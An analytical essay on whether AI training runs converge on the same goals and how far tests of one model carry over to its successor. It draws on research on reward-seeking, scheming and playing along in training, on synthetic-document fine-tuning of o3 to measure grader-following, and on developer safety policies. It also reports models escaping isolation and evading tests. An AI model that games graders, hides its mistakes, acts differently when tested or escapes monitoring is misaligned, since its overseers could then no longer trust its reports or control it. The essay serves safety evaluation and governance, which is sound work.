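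Outside games, the closest parallel is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Many different final goals give an agent reasons to acquire resources, stay in operation and keep its goals from changing. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips would both have reasons to acquire more computers and resist shutdown. If two reruns of training produced AIs with unrelated final goals, the AIs might behave alike while they gathered resources and differ only once they had enough to use on those goals.

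This idea is about what would be useful to an agent that already has goals, and it doesn't imply that training produces such an agent. A limited enough goal, such as putting one strawberry on a plate and then stopping, might also give an AI little reason to seek power, though researchers disagree about how easily an AI could have a goal like that.

Instrumental goals could also become final ones. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* compares hypotheses about what a future AI would want. In one, the AI comes to pursue knowledge, power or resources for their own sake because they were so often useful in training. If that happened in every training run, final goals would converge too.

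*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses an agent called PlaNet, whose strategy and goal are easy to tell apart. PlaNet learns a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state of the world from the previous state and action. It also learns a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in each state. To act, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and favours the sequences with the highest predicted reward.

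Suppose two reruns of such an agent keep learning after their developer releases them, but receive no more rewards. In unfamiliar situations, each can notice and correct its wrong predictions about the world, but it gets no feedback that would correct a mistaken reward model. The two agents' beliefs should grow more alike with experience, as chess programs' play does, while any difference in what they value stays. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

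### Do chess programs have goals at all?

Some people think the comparison with games fails before it reaches this point. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on LessWrong, observes that a chess program doesn't look for more games to win, set traps for weak opponents or object when its opponent makes an illegal move. Something that was really trying to win might do all of these. "Trying to win" describes the program well when it is choosing among legal moves. But many different goals would lead to the same legal moves, and chess training has no way to select the few that would also look like trying to win in the wider world.

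A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in the comments that chess programs do pursue goals and are safe because they can do so little. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in an edited chatroom conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. In an example they discuss, blending apples very well is no reason to say that a blender has a goal. Yudkowsky would start to say it had one if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the produce drawer and blended the apples there, and if it managed this in different houses. He calls AlphaGo "relatively narrowly consequentialist" because it steers towards an outcome, but only on a Go board.

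Under the behavioural definition of a goal, a chess program has one, since it brings about wins from a huge variety of positions. But the post is right that chess programs can act only on the board. This matters for retraining because two programs never meet a situation that would show whether they have the same goal elsewhere. Their goals seem to match partly because they have far fewer ways to differ than the goals of general AI systems do.

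### Would heavy training produce one final goal?

Those who expect retraining to produce the same goals can reasonably reply that developers do give a general AI an objective of a kind, because they score its work on a vast number of tasks. If one final goal led to higher scores than any other across all those tasks, every training run might produce an AI with that goal, and the obvious candidate is getting a high score.

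Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, examine which motivations such training should favour. They model an AI's behaviour as the product of many internal patterns, each of which makes certain actions more likely. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind actions that scored well, so a motivation gains influence if the actions it leads to score well. Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a second model that grades its work. An agent that cared only about writing correct code would lose some reward, because some of the tests contain mistakes that make correct code fail.

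They describe three families of motivation that could earn as much reward as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want reward for its own sake, or want something closely tied to whether training keeps their motivations in place.
- Schemers have some other long-term goal, such as making paperclips, and earn reward so that they will still have influence after release.
- Kludges are patchworks of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and flattering the grader, that together happen to earn full reward.

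All three can behave alike in training and so earn the same reward. Which one training produces then depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which include tendencies from pretraining and a bias toward simple or fast computations.

Kludges may become less likely as training becomes more varied. On a new kind of task, a kludge has no motivation that fits, whereas an agent that wants a high score can work out how to get one. Training then strengthens the general motivation more than the narrow ones. Greater variety should therefore lead separate runs to a few general goals, much as it made small language models commit firmly to one grammar rule or the other. But if developers used only a handful of reward schemes, one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

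### Evidence of reward-seeking

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training of this kind makes models seek reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They examined how far each version's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

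To change those beliefs, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. In earlier trials, the documents had described only one party's wishes, and the models seemed to infer that everyone else wanted the same, so the researchers could not tell whose wishes the models were following.

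Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to favor the programming style they believed the grader preferred more strongly when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred.

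These results come from one training run, so they don't show that a rerun would produce the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues also cite similar signs elsewhere, including early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check. If models from different companies show the tendency, a shared way of training is a more likely cause than an accident in one run.

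The test can't show why a model follows the grader. A model would do so if it valued high scores for their own sake, or if it wanted to protect some other goal by avoiding modification. Earning reward is useful for many purposes, so this convergence may be instrumental too.

"Reward" is also less definite than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes an AI that wants a high total reward for the whole episode from one that wants a high return on its current action. In the usual notation, the return on the action at step t is

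Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where each r is a reward and γ discounts later ones. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, which equals the reward for the episode. Training then can't separate the two goals. They could come apart after release, because an AI that cared only about its current action would have less reason to cooperate with its own later actions.

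Another kind of fitness-seeker wants influence over how the released system behaves. Suppose developers offered an AI a high reward for doing something harmful and convinced it that the offer was real. An AI that wanted reward would accept, but one that wanted influence might refuse because accepting could lead the developers to retrain it. Developers who kept rejecting models that accepted might end up with more models that want influence.

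Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of runs produced reward-seekers who all wanted the same kind of reward, 25% produced schemers and 15% produced kludges. Two reruns would belong to the same family about 45% of the time (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225). But two schemers could have different long-term goals, and two kludges could consist of different pieces. If reward-seekers were the only family whose members shared a goal, two reruns would have the same goal 36% of the time.

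Current models may not have a single goal of this kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models trained in games with exploitable flaws learned strategies that carried over to other settings only in limited ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

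### Objections to the selection model

Oliver Habryka objected that the selection model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen largely accepted this in a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), writing that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause. Reflection could make the goals of AIs from repeated training runs diverge, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or lead the AIs to the same conclusions from different starting points. No experiment described so far tests which is more likely.

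Almost any long-term goal could turn an AI into a schemer, so there are far more possible schemers than possible fitness-seekers. Mallen and Shlegeris list this as a consideration in favour of scheming. A commenter replied that such counts are worthless without an account of what neural networks tend to learn, and Davis makes the same complaint about arguments from the number of possible AIs. Another commenter expected the first dangerous AIs to earn far less than the maximum reward. In that case, the tendencies a model has before reinforcement learning would matter more than which motivations are fittest.

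Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that their model would help little if training were strongly path-dependent. Suppose an AI tries one way of cheating early on, gets caught a few times and never tries it again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. If training were rerun and the AI happened to try the subtler version first, it could learn to cheat throughout training. The two AIs would then have different motivations even though both runs used the same rewards.

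These objections make the case that every training run would produce the same final goal weaker than the case that every run would produce similar behaviour. Heavy training on scored tasks pushes the model in each run to learn what graders reward. The model could come to value the score itself or something that the score helps it get, and nobody can yet measure well the influences that determine which.

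### How often does training test a goal?

The comparison with classifiers also has a weakness. The rules on which the BERT models differed affected their labels only for certain kinds of sentence, whereas a general AI's goal would influence its behaviour in a great many situations. Training should therefore have far more chances to expose a wrong goal than a wrong labelling rule.

If two goals call for different actions in one training situation out of every 1,000, the probability that 10,000 independent situations include none of these is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. But meeting such a situation isn't always enough to correct the goal. In two of the games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, ordinary training needed about one level in ten to distinguish the goals. If two goals never call for different actions in training, more training won't separate them.

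In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky accepts much of this argument. He imagines a program that DeepMind trains to collect achievements in the video game Minecraft. If part of the program worked against those achievements in the kinds of world it trained on, that part would lower its score, and training could remove it. After enough training, the program would play superbly. A clever adversary could probably still find strange arrangements of the game world that it misjudged, as adversaries did with rings of stones in Go.

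He doubts this helps with the AI systems that worry him. The method works when developers can safely practise in the same conditions the system will later face, and can score everything they care about. He thinks no task that could protect the world from other dangerous AIs meets those requirements. This is a reason to expect trouble in situations developers can't rehearse, but training runs could still agree closely everywhere else.

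Even very broad training would not rule out reward-seeking. An AI whose goal was to do what its developers intended would act the same as one whose goal was high reward wherever the grader rewarded the intended behaviour, so adding more tasks of that sort would not distinguish them. When the grader made a mistake, the reward-seeking AI would get more reward.

### Human values and the inductive bias of children

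Pretraining is another reason to doubt that goals would vary between runs as the BERT models' rules did. General AI systems are trained on a vast amount of text about what people value, and developers can build on this by describing the character they want. Mallen and Shlegeris include this among their implicit priors, noting that the intended motivations may be especially salient to the AI. Any bias towards human-like values from pretraining would be the same in every run that used the same text.

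Alexander asked Yudkowsky why an AI punished for stealing shouldn't learn a real aversion to theft, as most children do, instead of learning only to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky answered that children learn this with the help of inborn machinery. Similarly, some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather because their genes provide for it, while a species without such genes would not. He estimates that the human genome holds about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain, shaped by conditions that gradient descent does not recreate.

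Children who come to share values are rather like reruns of one training procedure, because they have different experiences but much the same inductive bias. Two reruns of an AI's training also share an inductive bias, though not the human one. Yudkowsky's answer is therefore a reason to doubt that punishing an AI would give it human morals, but it doesn't suggest that two AIs trained this way would differ from each other.

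It also doesn't rule out that a model could learn human values from text. Mallen and Shlegeris think that pretraining still substantially influences models' behaviour after reinforcement learning, and that this influence will probably shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning. If the influence does shrink, agreement between runs will depend less on the pretraining text they share and more on what their graders reward.

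### Goals that make no difference to the score

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an essay by Mikhail Samin, argues that very capable systems would escape this pressure. An AI that understood it was in training would try to earn as much reward as it could, whatever it wanted, because otherwise training would change it. Write R(c, g) for the reward of a system with capability c and goal g. If every sufficiently capable system plays along, the reward depends on c alone, so

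∂R/∂g = 0.

Training would then keep improving the system's abilities without any pressure on what it used them for.

Samin argues that a goal might change as a system becomes more capable, even if training puts no pressure on the goal itself. Training would keep rebuilding the rest of the network, so a better design could take over and store its goal in a different place, and nothing would ensure that the old goal was carried over. He draws on studies of small networks that first memorise their training examples while a general solution slowly forms in the same weights, then suddenly takes over. He acknowledges that it's unclear how widely this happens.

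Samin's argument is more directly about whether developers can control an AI's goals than about whether different training runs would produce the same goals. In a footnote, he allows that training might favour goals with short descriptions. If that bias were strong, every run could produce the same goal, even though no reward had selected it. He also says that changing the random seed might change the goal, but on his account developers would have no way to steer the result towards anything they valued.

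Mallen starts from a similar point but expects a different outcome. A schemer has to keep track of why it is earning reward and be ready to stop when reward no longer serves its real goal. If that readiness never affects its actions in training, the computation behind it may gradually disappear, leaving a system whose final goal is reward. Samin's account allows many final goals, while Mallen's leads towards a few similar ones, and Højmark's experiment can't show which is right.

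### Would misaligned systems want the same things?

AI safety researchers debated this question online in 2020. One expected the advanced AIs in use at any given time to be aligned to about the same degree. This researcher reasoned that training such a system would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies, and that competitors would imitate whatever method had worked. Another agreed that the algorithms would be alike but expected different fine-tuning data to produce differences in alignment. He also asked why misaligned systems should be misaligned in the same direction.

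The reasons given in the reply were that exact copies would have the same goals, that fine-tuning would mostly preserve the goals of the original model, and that a misaligned AI that helped to build its successor could pass its goals on. The final reason was that even a system trained from scratch would usually learn similar substitutes for the intended goal if the basic training process stayed the same, because the same inductive bias would favour the simplest or fastest substitutes.

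Only this last reason applies to a rerun from scratch, and it matches what happened in CoinRun. The reason doesn't hold where two substitutes are about equally easy to learn, as in the mazes. The claim about fine-tuning is doubtful as a general rule, since brief fine-tuning has drastically changed some chatbots' behaviour.

Two systems could be equally misaligned without sharing a goal. Their goals could also fit the same description and still conflict, a point made in the 2020 exchange. Two AIs that each want their own reward to be high are like two people who each want to be king. If a developer repeated the first AI's training to produce the second, the second would show the same kind of behaviour but would have no reason to help the first get what it wanted.

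Close agreement between reruns wouldn't be good news in itself, either. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that when a reward is flawed, as with the mistaken tests in their coding example, the motivations the developer intended usually don't earn the most reward, whatever the random seed. More training on the same tests could make the reruns more alike while taking all of them further from what the developer wanted.

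## What one evaluated model says about its successor

The more similar the results of separate training runs are, the more a developer can rely on old test results for a new model. The two views of training lead to different ways of predicting what the new model will value.

If training runs converge on the same goals, the best guide to a new model's goals is what the runs have in common: the tasks, the data, the rewards and the behaviour of earlier models. Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' choices from the objects each agent had trained on. If runs converge, evaluating one model is largely a way of evaluating the procedure that produced it, and a developer could learn a good deal about an expensive model by first training cheaper ones in the same way.

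If training runs diverge, knowing the training procedure gives only the range of possible outcomes. The developer could train several models and count how often each outcome appears, but that gives only the odds for the next run. To learn the actual result, the developer has to wait for the finished model and inspect it. Inspection still doesn't work well for this, as Yang and Park found when they ranked pretrained models with a simple readout.

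Training runs converge on some properties and not others, so it helps to treat convergence as a quantity and work out how much evidence a test of one model provides about its successor at different levels of convergence.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

Consider one disposition at a time, such as a tendency to conceal mistakes when the model could get away with it. Call a model bad if it has this disposition and good if it doesn't. Suppose the developer knows the base rate b, the probability that a run produces a bad model. Let c be the probability that all runs of the procedure produce the same kind of model, good or bad. With probability 1 − c, each run is an independent draw. (In the previous section, c was the share of choices that training settles.)

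Suppose the first run passes a perfect test. If all runs share a disposition, a rerun will be good too. If they are independent, the rerun is bad with probability b, as it was before the test. A single pass doesn't change c, because the first run was equally likely to pass in either case. The rerun is therefore bad with probability

(1 − c)b.

If the first run fails, the rerun is certain to be bad when the runs share a disposition, and bad with probability b when they don't. The total is

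c + (1 − c)b.

With b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the risk for the rerun falls from 0.30 to 0.15 after a pass and rises to 0.65 after a failure. A failure changes the estimate more because it was the less likely result, and the difference grows as bad models become rarer. If only 1% of runs are bad and c is still 0.5, a pass lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%, but a failure raises it to 50.5%.

Real tests miss some bad models. Suppose the test passes every good model and also half of the bad ones. Out of 100 models, it would pass the 70 good ones and 15 of the 30 bad ones, so a model that has passed is itself bad with probability 15/85, or 0.18. If m is the share of bad models that the test misses, the risk for a rerun after a pass is

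c × bm/(1 − b + bm) + (1 − c)b.

The table gives the probability that a rerun is bad when b = 0.3.

| Probability that runs share a disposition | After passing a perfect test | After failing a perfect test | After passing a test that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| c = 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

With full convergence, the rerun is exactly as risky as the model the developer tested, and the remaining risk of 0.18 comes entirely from the test's misses. At c = 0.5, the risk is 0.24. A perfect test would lower it to 0.15, while full convergence would lower it only to 0.18.

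A second run gives some information about c. If one run passes a perfect test and another fails it, the runs don't all share a disposition. If both pass, the probability that they share one rises from 0.5 to 0.59 (0.35/0.595), and if both fail, it rises to 0.77. Two failures would be unusual if the runs were independent, so they are stronger evidence of a common cause than two passes.

Each disposition has its own value of c. For AlphaZero, c would be close to 1 for not giving the queen away and much lower for the choice of reply to the Ruy Lopez. So if two reruns produce similarly polite models, the developer has learned little about whether those models would also be similar in concealing mistakes. Real training also doesn't fit this all-or-nothing model exactly. Two runs that start from the same pretrained weights may turn out alike when two runs from scratch would not.

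### How many clean runs would be enough

Developers rarely know b. Suppose that a developer starts with no idea of it, treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and that the runs are independent once b is fixed. After n runs have all passed a perfect test, the probability that the next one is bad is

∫₀¹ b(1 − b)ⁿ db / ∫₀¹ (1 − b)ⁿ db = 1/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It puts the chance that the next model is bad at 1/2 before any test, 1/3 after one pass and 1/12 after ten. One good model suggests that the procedure doesn't often produce bad ones, so it is some evidence about the next model even when the runs share nothing but their procedure. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. Treating every b as equally likely means expecting half of all runs to be bad, and a developer with good reasons to think bad models are rare should start from a lower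 figure.

Another approach needs no starting assumption about b, the share of runs that are bad. The probability that n independent runs all come out good is (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 0.05, this first drops below 5% at n = 59, so a developer needs 59 runs, all clean, to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of bad models is below 5%. If the test misses half of the bad models, the developer needs 119.

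Rare outcomes take far more runs to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs, a developer would have to train about 1,500 models, since the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or just under 0.05. A batch of 512, the size of the one that contained the maze outlier Agent-439, would have only about a 64% chance of including such a case.

At 40 minutes each, 59 maze agents would take about 39 hours to train on one graphics processor, and 1,500 would take about six weeks. Even 59 runs would be impractical for a model that takes months to train on thousands of processors. A developer could repeat only the post-training, which takes much less computation, but every run would share the chance effects of the same pretraining. Training many small models instead would show the variation from both stages, but the results would apply to the large model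 only if dispositions stay the same as models get larger, which is part of what the developer wants to find out.

These counts also assume that the runs are independent. If all the runs share a disposition, one clean run on a perfect test is enough to clear all of them, and the other 58 add no information. If they share a bad disposition that the test always misses, all 59 will pass, and the developer will be more confident in the wrong conclusion than after a single pass.

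### A rerun, new post-training and a new base model

The successor discussed so far is a plain rerun of training, which developers seldom release. More often, they apply new post-training to the same base model. This keeps the pretrained weights, including any effects of chance in pretraining, but changes some of the later data and rewards. Less often, they train a new base model, which lets chance affect both stages afresh and usually changes the data and model size too, though traits can still carry over through reused data or rewards.

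Which of these successors would most resemble the original can depend on the trait. Liu and colleagues found that the mix of training answers affected a model's political leanings far more than the seed did. For political opinions, a rerun of the whole procedure might therefore match the original better than a model with the same base and different post-training data. In Yang and Park's work with cities, the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, so a copy fine-tuned again from the same base would probably match the original better than a full rerun.

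To cover a changed procedure, the model needs a second base rate. Let k be the probability that the successor keeps the tested model's disposition, and let b′ be the share of bad models that the new procedure produces when it does not. After a pass on a perfect test, the successor is bad with probability

(1 − k)b′,

and after a failure with probability k + (1 − k)b′. Suppose that k is 0.5 and that a new reward doubles the base rate from 0.3 to 0.6. The successor to a model that passed is then bad with probability 0.30, the same as an untested model from the old procedure. The change in reward has cancelled the whole benefit of the pass. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have been a case of this kind, since the company believes that its changes weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. However carefully OpenAI had tested the previous version, those results could not have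 covered the effect of the new rewards.

A more capable successor raises a further problem, even if k is 1. It may be able to do things its predecessor could not, such as hiding its mistakes from the people who check its work. The predecessor may have been just as disposed to do them, and passed its evaluation only because it never had the opportunity.

### Keeping the best of several runs

A developer who expects training runs to differ might train several models, test them all and release the best. This works well, but only for faults that the tests can detect.

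If runs are independent, b = 0.3, and the developer uses the test that misses half of the bad models, about 85 of every 100 models trained will pass, and about 15 of those will be bad. Training 1,000 models makes both numbers ten times larger, so a model picked at random from those that pass is still bad with probability of about 0.18. Picking the model with the highest score can raise that probability if the bad disposition helps the score, as flattery does when users rate the answers.

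Selection also changes which bad models are left. Some tests miss bad models at random, so running them again might catch a model that passed the first time. Other tests always miss a particular kind of model. For example, a test for concealed mistakes might never catch a model that can detect when it is being tested. After selection with such a test, the only bad models left are ones it can't catch, so running it again is useless. A different test might help. If it also misses half of the bad models, but not systematically the same ones, a model that passes both tests is bad with probability 0.10. If both tests miss the same models, the probability stays at 0.18.

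Suppose instead that a developer trains one model, sees it fail, reruns the training and sees the second model pass. If the runs are independent, the second model is bad with probability 0.18, like any other model that has passed. But at c = 0.5, the first failure had already raised the risk for the second model to 0.65. If the test's misses are random, a pass then lowers it only to

0.65 × 0.5 / (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35) = 0.48.

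With full convergence, the second model is certainly bad and the test has missed it. A developer who keeps changing the seed until a model passes, then reports only the pass, leaves out the earlier failures, which are the most important evidence. Changing the training in response to a failure is more promising because it can lower the base rate of bad models. But if the developer keeps making changes until the test stops finding a problem, some of those changes may have removed only the signs the test detects.

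### Why convergence makes failures correlated

Convergence doesn't change the average number of bad models. It changes how they are distributed. Suppose a developer trains five models to check one another's work, so that the arrangement breaks down only if all five are bad. With b = 0.3 and independent runs, that happens with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. At c = 0.5 it is about 15%, more than 60 times as likely:

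0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.15.

The chance that all five are good also rises, from 17% to 43%. That helps a developer who needs every model to work, but a developer who relies on the models to catch each other's faults should worry about the 15%.

The same reasoning applies to replacing a faulty model. A retrained model has a fair chance of lacking the fault if training runs are independent, but will probably have it too if they converge. Buying a model from another company may not help much either, since separately developed Go programs all misjudged rings of stones.

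All copies of a released model have the same weights and therefore the same dispositions, however much separate training runs would have differed. If a fault occurred in only one training run out of 500, and the developer released the model from that run, every copy would have the fault.

### What the EU code lets developers reuse

The European Union's rules include a form of carry-over. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security part of the code, which the European Commission considers relevant only to a small number of companies.

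Developers who sign the code of practice must have independent outside evaluators test their models. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. One is for developers who can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The other is for a model that the developer can show to be "similarly safe" to another model that already complies with the code, based on similar benchmark results and similar characteristics, such as architecture. Usually only the company that made both models has that information, so the exemption mostly lets a developer rely on its own earlier model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also don't have to publish summaries of their safety reports for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

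This amounts to assuming a high c for models with similar benchmark scores. The assumption is reasonable for risks that come from a model's abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, because runs with the same method tend to have similar abilities and a benchmark can measure them. It is much weaker for dispositions. McCoy's hundred BERT models had the same architecture and nearly equal benchmark scores, yet they differed widely on swapped sentences. Equal scores could support the claim that two models are equally safe only if the benchmark included situations in which good and bad dispositions lead to different behaviour.

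### When Google and Anthropic test again

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for its most advanced models, two versions count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. New post-training on an old base therefore produces a new version of the same model. Fully rerunning pretraining would presumably produce a new model, even with identical data.

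Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google assesses whether the model is close to capability levels that could lead to severe harm. It repeats this assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To determine whether a version meets these conditions, Google checks it after post-training, looking at factors such as its origin, size and results on general benchmarks.

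These triggers make sense as long as the case for safety is that the model can't do much harm. A model that can't evade its developer's monitoring is safe in that respect whatever its goals are, and so is a successor with the same limits. But once a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its undermining human control, Google periodically assesses its misalignment risk. One reason it may accept the risk is that it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm.

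That judgement concerns the model's dispositions, which new post-training can change without making the model more capable. Fine-tuning on insecure code did this to some chatbots. A version that changed in this way would not meet the two conditions for a new capability assessment, so Google would have to notice the change in its reviews of the remaining risk. Those reviews may consider the model's propensities, but the policy doesn't require this.

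Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones, with capability and alignment evaluations for each. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, but it must justify the grouping. For alignment, having the same base and the same rewards is a better justification than having the same benchmark scores.

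Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly above those it has analysed. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

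The difference in wording matters if a retrained successor has worse dispositions but no new abilities. An internal model like this could require an analysis because its risk would be higher, but the rule for public releases would not require one for a public model, whose full treatment could wait for the next Risk Report. The public model may still be tested before then, because Anthropic also publishes with new releases a system card that describes the model's abilities and safety tests.

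Anthropic also says that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies might be able to manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. In the probability model, a bad predecessor would then raise both k, the chance that the successor keeps the predecessor's disposition, and m, the chance that a test misses it. Passing the test would therefore be the weakest evidence of safety when the predecessor was bad.

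### OpenAI's safety reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's recent documents depend less on earlier models having behaved well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about the risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and acknowledges that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

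OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model can't move to the next stage until a safety review has examined both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives a detailed account.

OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It tightened its requirements after a research model got past its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In another breach, on 20 September, an agent training on a search task exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three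 minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has also set up a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Barriers and off switches like these don't depend on predicting the new model's goals, provided the model isn't capable enough to get round them.

OpenAI must test a model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it before staff can use it outside the isolated environment. Some of these tests replay records of work from OpenAI's coding tool Codex to measure how the model tends to behave. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more evaluations and reviews the monitoring warnings from internal use for changes in the underlying model's behaviour. OpenAI gathers this evidence separately for each model, so the process relies little on good dispositions carrying over from one model to the next. Problems that staff encounter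 with a model can still affect the decision to release it.

OpenAI's formal reports follow rules more like those of the other companies. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models OpenAI has released externally, and in some cases to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company reconsiders its model reports for the EU at least every six months, and must revise them if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Blockport does not list a change in dispositions alone as a trigger.

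OpenAI does rely on carry-over when it turns old failures into new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and wrote adversarial evaluations based on the failures it had seen. It found that improving on these evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use. It recommends that evaluations match the kind and length of work a model will do, because actions that are each acceptable can together lead to a harmful result.

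Reusing failures in this way is sounder than reusing passes. At c = 0.5 and a base rate of 1%, one observed failure makes the same failure in a rerun about 50 times as likely, so it is well worth testing for. If the successor does not share the fault, the developer has lost only the effort of running the test. Relying on an old pass is riskier, because the developer could deploy a successor with a new fault without having tested for it.
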